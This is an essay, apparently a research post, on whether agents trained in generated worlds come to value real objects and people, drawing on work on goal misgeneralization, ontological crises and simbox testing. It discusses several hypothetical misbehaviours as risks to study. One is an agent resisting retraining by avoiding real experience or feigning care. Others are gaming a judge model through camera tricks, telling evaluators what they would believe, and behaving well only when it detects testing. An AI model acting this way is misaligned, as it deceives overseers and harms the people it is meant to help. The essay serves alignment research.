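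| Virtual objects as digital objects | Digital eggplants, if the model maintains any | A digital figure with no feelings | A world model that keeps lasting objects, or one detailed enough to contain minds |

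## What would the agent value after moving from the generated world to the real one?

A mayor visits a flooded district to be photographed handing out blankets. His concept of a flood victim refers to the people in front of him, and he can tell which of them are cold. But he goes home when the photographer's battery dies, because he can no longer get the photograph he wanted.

Suppose the more generous theories of reference are right, and an agent trained on a generated street arrives in the real world with a concept of people that refers to real people. Like the mayor, it might still want only certain scenes with people in them. Its behavior on a real street would depend on what training attached its values to, and on what happens to those values when its world changes.

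### Values about things nobody observes

John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people value things in their model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which people infer from observations but never observe directly. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Merely believing that her friend is happy wouldn't fulfil her wish.

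Let Z stand for the latent variables, D for the data that an agent has received, and u for how much it values a state of affairs. The agent can compute only its best estimate:

E[u(Z) | D]

But the agent wants u(Z) itself to be high. The difference matters when an action would improve the data without improving Z. Suppose the agent is considering propping up a woman who has fallen. If it values her recovery, it judges the plan by its current knowledge that propping her up won't treat a concussion, even if the next minute of video will look good. It would rate the plan highly if it valued the video instead.

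The agent receives its training rewards as data. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves, but she can't object to killings the pictures don't show, so the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. A judge model that scores a rescue from its frames has the same weakness.

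Training may still produce values about things other than data. Human nerves deliver data too, and people come to care about one another. For this to happen in the agent, its model has to contain a variable that represents the thing valued, and the value has to attach to that variable.

An agent might learn such a variable from a generated street even though nobody there is injured. In real footage, people who land hard often limp afterwards, so a good video world model will generate limps after hard falls. The agent could predict the frames better by keeping track of something like how badly a person is hurt. If it came to value a low score on this variable, it would resemble the person in Wentworth's example who wants ghosts to be happy, because nothing in its world could fulfil its wish. That would change when the agent reached a real street, where there would be injuries for the variable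 to track. This is the most hopeful account of the move, since the agent's values wouldn't have to change.

However, the variable might capture only what was useful for predicting frames. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, pointed out that an AI could model people accurately in many ways. One is to model them as mechanisms that keep their oxygen and water in balance, which would be a poor basis for learning what they value. Cannell replied that a brain-like agent would model others much as human brains do. Steiner partly agreed, but thought an AI from an unearthly environment could still miss whole dimensions of human values. A variable that predicts limping could likewise leave out whether the woman wanted help.

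### When the agent's model of the world changes

The agent may also learn that a neural network generated the street it grew up in. This kind of discovery can cause what Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using an ontology, a model of what its environment contains, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this before it can plan.

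People have resolved such crises in different ways. When chemists found that jade is two different minerals, buyers kept valuing both, but someone who learns that her gold is pyrite usually stops valuing it. In both cases one category turned out to be two, and the chemistry alone didn't determine what people should keep valuing.

An agent that has always wanted to help "people" faces a similar choice when it learns that some are generated and some are real. Its upbringing is consistent with several answers. It could go on caring about both, or only about the generated people it knew. It could also decide that it had wanted to help real people all along, and that the generated ones were pictures of them.

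De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases, and points to some possible approaches. A natural one is to translate the old goal into the new model. For each state s′ in the new model, the agent finds the mixture of old states s that behaves most like it, and values s′ accordingly:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) U_old(s)

Here φ(s | s′) is the share of old state s in the mixture, and U is the value of a state.

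In a small example with invented numbers, someone who has fallen is either well, worth 1, or hurt, worth 0, in the agent's old model. In the next two minutes, people who are well stumble 2% of the time and people who are hurt 60% of the time. The new model adds a third state, concussion, in which people stumble 8% of the time. A mixture of about 90% "well" and 10% "hurt" gives the same rate, so the agent values a concussed woman's condition at about 0.9 and has little reason to call a doctor, although she may be in danger.

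Matching behaviour over a whole day would help, because the symptoms of a concussion often appear later. But it would not distinguish real people from generated ones who behave the same way. A generated pedestrian who stumbles 2% of the time would still get the full value of 1. Generated pedestrians are also easy to produce, so an agent using this translation might do better, by its own values, to fill a data centre with healthy-looking pedestrians than to cross the road and help a real person.

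### Slow switching

An agent might also move without learning anything about where it came from. In the late 1980s, the philosophers Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed travellers in this position. Suppose a woman goes to sleep on Earth and wakes up on a planet just like it, except that the lakes and taps contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. On her first morning, her word "water" still refers to H₂O, so she is wrong when she says there is water in her glass. But after she has spent years drinking the local liquid and talking to the neighbours about it, her word plausibly refers to that liquid instead.

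Philosophers call this slow switching. The traveller doesn't notice the change, and Boghossian used such cases to question how well people can know their own thoughts if reference depends on their surroundings.

If an agent kept learning in a real kitchen, real eggplants would activate its eggplant concept every day, and the concept would persist because it helped the agent handle them. On theories on which a concept's history of selection determines what it is about, the concept would gradually come to be about real eggplants. If the developers stopped all learning before they delivered the robot, the concept would have no such history. On those theories, the robot could work in a real kitchen for ten years and its concept would still be about eggplant-like frames.

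Whether the agent's values would switch too depends on what they are attached to. If it simply wants eggplants in sinks, its goal should switch when the concept does. In the same way, the traveller who wanted water ends up wanting the local liquid, and she is no worse off as long as it quenches her thirst.

Her love for her daughter is different. If she found a perfect double of her daughter on the new planet, she might come to love the double, but once she learned the truth, she would want to know what had happened to her own child. An agent could have similar attachments to particular generated people, though today's generated scenes last only minutes, which leaves little time for such attachments to form.

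If the agent values seeing something, that value might not switch at all. For example, if it wants to see distressed faces relax, real and generated faces satisfy that want equally well. Its concept of a person could come to refer to real people without changing what it wants.

Even if the values do switch, the agent has to act before then. The traveller can be wrong about water for years without hurting anyone, but an agent with the equivalent of twenty years' experience of generated streets could meet a real injured person on its first day.

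### An agent that protects its old values

If someone tells the traveller what has happened, she can decide to keep using "water" for the liquid at home. An agent that knows about its move could similarly decide to keep its values referring to things in the generated world.

Suppose the agent cares about generated people and understands that more experience will redirect its care towards real ones. By its present values, this would be a loss, because generated people would no longer have its help. It might avoid real experience or try to persuade the developers to keep the old street running. It might also treat real people well so that nobody decides to retrain it, which would look to an observer just like caring about them.

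The agent could do this only if it understood how learning changes it, had some influence over that process, and saw the change as a loss. But an agent that wanted to help people, whoever they turned out to be, could treat the discovery as correcting a mistake about who they were. It would then have a reason to welcome the new experience.

### Cannell's proposal

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) presents a plan for testing altruistic agents that avoids much of this problem, because the agent that grows up in simulation need not be the one that developers release. Developers would compare designs in many simboxes, which are simulations closed off so that nothing inside can affect the outside world. They would then take a design that reliably produced altruistic agents and use it to train a new agent outside the simboxes.

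Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and Cannell thinks it would be reckless to test a powerful AI for the first time in reality. Defenders of the plan emphasize that the agent's design carries over, so its memories and whole model don't need to. But Cannell allows for transferring an entire agent if the benefits are large enough compared with the risk.

In the design Cannell favours, an agent starts out pursuing empowerment, roughly its own ability to influence the future. As it grows up among other agents, it learns to predict them and so forms a model of what they want. A built-in circuit then has to find this model among everything the agent has learned and connect it to the agent's own goals. He thinks evolution solved this problem with crude detectors. A newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley face, but that is enough to locate the much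 better concept of a face the baby learns later.

If this worked, the agent would value what other people want, which is a latent variable in Wentworth's sense. The smile would only help the circuit identify those wants. But such a circuit can also end up responding to an appearance instead, as in Cannell's example of sexual attraction to pictures of people.

Human judges would score the agents on how they treated others when their interests conflicted. In one final test, an agent that has gained great magical powers can either rule its world forever or give its life to bring everyone else back. The agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges, unlike agents trained on rewards from a judge model. But developers would use the scores to choose between designs, so they could keep a design that only made agents look kind.

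### Is the simulated world realistic enough?

Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) considers the plan fairly promising but doubts that developers could afford enough computing power for a realistic test. A small village may be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources may also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. A commenter adds that the test is useful only if the other inhabitants have humanlike minds, and doubts that anyone could make such minds without copying human ones.

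Cannell proposes to fill the world with agents of the kind he wants to test, running many of them together so that they share most of their memory. The program would simulate the surroundings in detail only where an agent was looking. He also argues that the exact physics matters little, because intelligent agents can learn whatever physics their world has. This setup is a good way to test whether agents help each other, but it is less convincing as evidence that agents of the same design will care about humans, who may think much more slowly than the agents do and want different things.

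Steven Byrnes raised a related problem in the comments on Cannell's post. If developers have to retrain the agent in the real world, the detector that guides its altruism has to work on real people. Byrnes asked whether anyone could write such a detector. Cannell suggested that researchers could either copy the brain's empathy system, which responds to signs such as gaze and tone of voice, or find the part of a simulated agent that models other agents and build it into the next agent. The second method would bring something learned in simulation into the real world, so it would again be unclear what that part referred to.

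A more basic objection is that the same design can produce a kind agent in one world and a dangerous one in another. Defenders answer that developers can test the design in a wide range of worlds. The value of such testing depends on whether those worlds include the conditions under which the design produces a dangerous agent.

### What if the agent discovers the simulation?

An agent that knew people were testing it could behave well just to pass. Cannell therefore wants the agents to live in low-tech worlds, with magic instead of machines and no concept of computation. He would also avoid religions in which a god judges people's kindness, because believers would have a selfish reason to be kind. He argues that intelligence alone wouldn't let the agents work out that they were being tested, since a genius in a village in 400 BCE would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato.

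The *Blog post review* considers how an agent might discover that its world is simulated. If the world seemed large enough to contain planet-sized computers, the agent might try to build one and fail. The reviewer guesses that the simulation would probably shut down then. The reviewer also thinks it far-fetched that an agent would notice subtler flaws, such as an unrealistic stock market, since most people couldn't tell a real one from a fake one either.

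Real footage might help an agent's values refer to real things, but it also makes this kind of secrecy much harder. Cannell considers it an advantage that an agent from a cartoon world would have no reason to accept ours as real. But a street generated from real video may contain phones, screens and security cameras, which would help the agent work out that someone was testing it. SIMA 2 had also learned from human writing, through Gemini, before it practised in Genie 3, so it couldn't have been as ignorant as Cannell's test requires.

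### Back to the pavement

Suppose an agent raised on a generated street sees a real woman slip and hit her head. It may call an ambulance because she is hurt, because it wants to avoid retraining, or because paramedics tend to make people look better. In less ordinary cases, these motives would lead to different actions.

| What happens | Care extends to real people | Care stays with generated people | Care attaches to certain sights |
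|---|---|---|---|
| She smiles and says she is fine | The agent asks about her head and watches for signs of concussion | It helps only if this serves another purpose | It leaves |
| The agent's camera fails | It calls out to her or finds someone who can help | It has no reason of its own to continue | It loses interest or repairs the camera |
| It could return to the generated street | It stays while she needs help | It returns | It goes wherever it will see more relaxed faces |
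| It learns that generated people feel nothing | It stops treating them as people in need | It keeps caring about them, unless its care depended on their having feelings | Nothing changes |
| It could replace her with a generated copy that always smiles | It refuses | It may accept, since this adds another generated person | It accepts |

The last row resembles a test in the *Blog post review*, which asks how an agent would handle mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). An agent that cared about people would want the copy to be faithful, and wouldn't press anyone to accept it until they were satisfied that it was. The reviewer worries about an agent that creates many beings who look like flourishing humans but lack something important inside.

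An agent could also care equally about real and generated people. It would watch the woman for signs of concussion and refuse to replace her, but it might leave her if a thousand generated pedestrians fell over at the same moment.

The agent seems least likely to learn during training to care only about generated people, because nothing in a generated street rewards it for preferring them to real people it has never met. This becomes more likely if the agent forms lasting attachments to generated people and then learns that they were generated. The agent can learn to care about sights without that history, since a judge model that scores frames already rewards it for doing so. It seems more likely to care about real people if it starts from a language model and already has a concept of people that its values can refer to.

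## How could learned values be tied to real things, and how could this be checked?

An agent that starts from a language model may attach its goals to concepts it already has. Whether those goals refer to real things then depends partly on whether the agent's words do.

### Reference through language

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply Kripke's account of reference through chains of speakers to language models. A person can talk about the mathematician Peano even if her only substantial belief about him is false, because her community's use of the name goes back to him. Ants that happened to trace his name in the sand would not be referring to anybody.

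A language model learns from text with this kind of history, so its words may refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether the model counts as a member of the speech community. One doubt is whether it can intend to use a word as others do. That intention can be minimal, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community, but they leave open whether a language model has it. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to Peano, even if its words do. That question matters here because the agent itself would have to care about eggplants.

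Their account is more encouraging about things an agent can't recognise. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she calls an elm a beech, because she uses "beech" to mean whatever tree experts mean by it. Likewise, an agent's word "concussion" could refer to concussion even if the agent couldn't recognise one. If it wanted the fallen pedestrian not to have what doctors call a concussion, it would have a reason to fetch a doctor.

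A goal less clearly inherits this reference when a judge model does the scoring. In *World-Gymnast*, the developers' word "eggplant" refers to eggplants, and GPT-4o's word may too, but the judge contributes only a score to the training. The agent could follow the instruction only for the sake of the score, as an employee can do everything in a job description only for the salary. Its goal inherits the word's reference only if it comes to pursue what the word stands for, and we can't tell from the score whether it has.

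A word can tie a policy's goal to something only if it affects what the policy does, and some robot policies barely use the words in their instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot policy trained to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. According to *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), training a policy to produce actions gradually weakens the connections between words and images that it started with, and makes it tend to grasp almost regardless of the instruction.

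### Contact with real objects

Handling real things exposes an agent's mistakes even if no judge notices them. If the agent mistakes a rolled-up purple sock for an eggplant, the sock folds in the gripper, and if it reaches for a picture of an eggplant, the gripper hits glass. To keep learning from such failures, the agent must track properties that eggplants have and pictures lack. According to theories that tie a concept's content to its history of success, the agent's eggplant concept can then come to be about real eggplants.

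The agent itself has to learn from the failures, though. *World-Gymnast* used its real rollouts to train the world model, while the policy still practised on generated frames.

Contact with real things also corrects an agent's beliefs and movements more readily than its goal. Suppose a physical robot practises in a real kitchen while a judge model scores the view from a camera. The robot will soon learn the difference between an eggplant and a picture of one, but it could use this knowledge to pursue a goal about pictures. The reward would rarely discourage that goal, because the easiest way to get a picture of an eggplant in the sink is usually to put one there. To discourage it, developers could make the reward depend on more than the picture, for example by putting scales under the sink or having someone cook the eggplant. An agent could fool the camera, the scales or the cook, but it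 would be hard to satisfy all three without a real eggplant.

The agent has no such quick check with the pedestrian. If it props up a woman with a concussion, she may well stay upright, and the agent gets no sign that it has done anything wrong, because her headache begins six hours later, when she is at home.

### Feedback from people about what happened

Someone could phone her the next day. A reward that depended on her answer, or on a doctor's report, would reflect consequences that no camera showed during training.

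Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that developers' feedback can't depend directly on anything they don't observe. Better instruments can let them observe more. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a brain scan after a fall can reveal bleeding that bystanders couldn't see. But this kind of feedback is slow and scarce, and developers can't injure people to get more of it.

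People also make mistakes, and an agent can learn to rely on them. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator thinks the answer is right. They prove two results about agents capable enough to do as well as possible in any situation:

- If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe, even when it knows better.
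- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent of this kind. This holds for any training method that has no preference among equally capable agents.

For example, an engineer might train an AI to say whether code is correct, and all her labels might be right. The AI could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what she would say. Its answers would differ between the two cases only on code with bugs too subtle for her to find.

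An agent that learns from phone calls could similarly come to want people to be well, or to want them to say that they are well. These goals differ when someone is too polite to complain or doesn't know that she is ill. Phone calls would still be much better than frames, because it is easier to get someone with an untreated head injury to smile on the pavement than to get her to say sincerely the next day that she is well. The agent would have to learn a lot about real injuries just to get good reports.

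### Why ordinary behaviour can't identify the goal

Developers who had used all three methods would still want to know what their agent had come to value. In *World-Gymnast*'s kitchen or a real one, watching it succeed won't tell them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem as one of inference:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

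Here R is a possible goal and τ is an observed rollout. The prior η(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal is to produce that rollout. In an ordinary kitchen, all three eggplant goals call for the same movements, so p(τ | R) is the same for each and cancels out. Even after a thousand successful rollouts, an observer knows no more about which of the three goals the agent has than at the start.

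Langosco and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in practice, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

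That test suggested that the agent's goal wasn't to get the coin, but it could still have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to keep moving right. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Even in a game this simple, developers may need to test an agent in several unusual situations to narrow down its goal.

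The training levels had varied layouts, but this didn't help because the coin's position never varied. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

### How often the goals must come apart in training

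In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later tested how rare the revealing cases can be. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough.

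They also prove that training can fail to correct a mouse that cares only about the corner when too few mazes have the cheese elsewhere. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner. On average, this mouse scores at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01, a training run that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it.

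Their remedy is to choose mazes by the agent's regret in each one:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program selects more of those mazes. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods tested worked when only 1% of the original mazes were of this kind. One method worked even when none were, provided it could edit ordinary mazes into mazes of this kind.

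This approach needs revealing cases and a correct reward in each. The eggplant behind the tap is a revealing case, but the reward there will be wrong if the judge is fooled. No case inside a generated kitchen can separate a goal about real eggplants from one about generated eggplants, because even after editing, every eggplant there is generated.

Some training with real things therefore seems necessary, and its timing may matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession. The agents then chose between objects in 276 pairings. Their choices were orderly enough that scores fitted to some of the pairings predicted, about 90% of the time, which object an agent would choose more often in the others.

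Values from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, agents also valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises those values until the goal object's value reaches a target. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the target is 10. A generated eggplant has only the look of an eggplant, while a real one has the look and the weight.

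| Order of training | Value of the look | Value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Generated eggplants, then real ones | 10 | 0 |
| Real eggplants only | 5 | 5 |
| Real eggplants, then generated ones | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, the look is already worth 10 when the real eggplants arrive, so nothing leads the agent to value the weight. The solution is to offer real eggplants alongside pictures of them and reward only the real ones. The look then no longer distinguishes the right choice, so the agent has to value something the pictures lack.

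Brown and Young's agents were small networks in toy mazes. A version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order may matter less than the table suggests. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will come to value. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

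### Four tests

Developers could put an agent in situations where the three eggplant goals lead to different behaviour. The table applies to an agent that has a lasting goal, knows when a scene is generated and has no instruction to follow.

| Situation | Wants real eggplants in real sinks | Wants generated eggplants in generated sinks | Wants frames that a judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real eggplant lies on a counter beside a screen that shows one in a sink | Puts the real eggplant in the sink | Has no reason to act | Points its camera at the screen |
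| An eggplant behind the tap looks to the judge as if it is in the sink, but the agent has a second camera that shows where it is | Moves it if the kitchen is real | Moves it if the kitchen is generated | Leaves it |
| The agent has put an eggplant in the sink, but a cloth has fallen over it and the judge sees no eggplant | Leaves the cloth | Leaves the cloth | Removes the cloth |
| Developers truthfully tell the agent which of two kitchens is generated and let it choose where to work | Chooses the real kitchen | Chooses the generated kitchen | Chooses whichever gives acceptable frames sooner |

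A brief search found no study that had used any of these tests on an agent trained in a generated world. The closest result comes from *PointVLA* (2025), which replaced a bottle of laundry detergent with a picture of it on a screen. The bottle and the picture looked very similar from the robot's top camera, and two ordinary policies, OpenVLA and DexVLA, repeatedly reached for the picture. The PointVLA policy, which also uses three-dimensional information, detected that no bottle was there.

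OpenVLA probably couldn't tell the picture from the bottle, so we shouldn't conclude that it prefers pictures. The policy in *World-Gymnast* is built on OpenVLA, so the screen test might measure the policy's vision more than its values. Developers should first check that an agent can tell objects from pictures when it has some other reason to, and only then test which it prefers.

Habit can produce the opposite error, where an agent seems to care about a real eggplant but is only repeating a movement. When researchers removed the salad dressing in *LIBERO-PRO*, the robot still grasped at the dressing's usual spot. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) warns that policies can succeed in scenes with several objects by relying on where each object usually is. Developers can reduce this problem by moving the eggplant, the sink and the screen between trials.

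An agent that wanted real eggplants might still leave the eggplant behind the tap because it was bad at using the second camera. Suppose it would do so 45% of the time, and an agent that wanted acceptable frames would do so 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) By the formula above, finding the eggplant left there would then favour the goal about frames by only 2 to 1. If earlier trials had shown that the agent used the camera well, so that the 45% fell to 5%, the same result would favour that goal by 18 to 1.

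The agent might also move the eggplant because it predicts that the judge may see the second camera's view. Mei and colleagues note that generated objects can appear, vanish or deform, so the two views of a generated kitchen might not agree.

In the cloth test, an agent that wants a real eggplant in the sink might lift the cloth just to check, so developers could look at what it does next. If it puts the cloth back or leaves the sink alone after seeing the eggplant, it was probably checking. If it arranges the eggplant in front of the judge's camera, it probably cares about the frames. A similar test with a pedestrian could use a woman who has asked to stay sitting on the pavement until her dizziness passes. She looks as if nobody has helped her, so an agent that wants a good picture has a reason to pull her to her feet.

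The last test works only if the agent understands what the developers tell it and believes them. If they have described generated scenes as real, it has reason to doubt them. It may also choose the real kitchen because it expects people to approve, which is the problem that Friedl and colleagues describe. Asking the agent what it values has the same weakness. A choice that takes extra effort is better evidence than an answer. Developers could make the real kitchen slower to work in and see how much extra effort the agent will accept, though an agent that wanted to avoid retraining might accept quite a lot.

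### What probes could add

Researchers can also look inside the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies that are decision trees, which people can read. One such policy learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner of a grid, and its rules alone showed that it hadn't learned to reach the goal in general. A policy with seven billion weights has no rules that people can read, so researchers would need probes.

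*General agents contain world models* shows that, under strong assumptions, a capable agent's model of its environment can be recovered from its policy, so probes should have something to find. But that model describes what the agent expects to happen. An agent that wants real eggplants and one that wants pictures of them may expect the same things, so the model may not show which of the two an agent wants.

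To learn what the agent's goal is, researchers could look for its internal representations of where the eggplant is and whether the judge would accept the frame. They could then alter each in turn and see which changes the agent's plan. They would have to hold the expected picture fixed while altering the eggplant's location, because an agent whose goal is a good picture also needs to know where the eggplant is. If a probe found that the agent has no internal distinction between real and generated eggplants, its goal could hardly favour one over the other.

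Different parts of an agent can point to different goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent included a critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that it valued the end of the level highly, whether or not a coin was there. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, ran on through the wall. Someone who had examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop.

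Friedl and colleagues' second result covers training methods that depend only on behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that also used probes. But if developers reward an agent for what a probe shows, the agent may learn to produce the rewarded probe readings without changing its goal. It would be safer to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking.

The most useful probe would detect whether the agent keeps track of the fallen pedestrian's injuries separately from how she looks, and whether its plans depend on those injuries. To build one, researchers would need cases in which they knew who was hurt and who only looked hurt. Hospital records might provide such cases, but a generated street can't.
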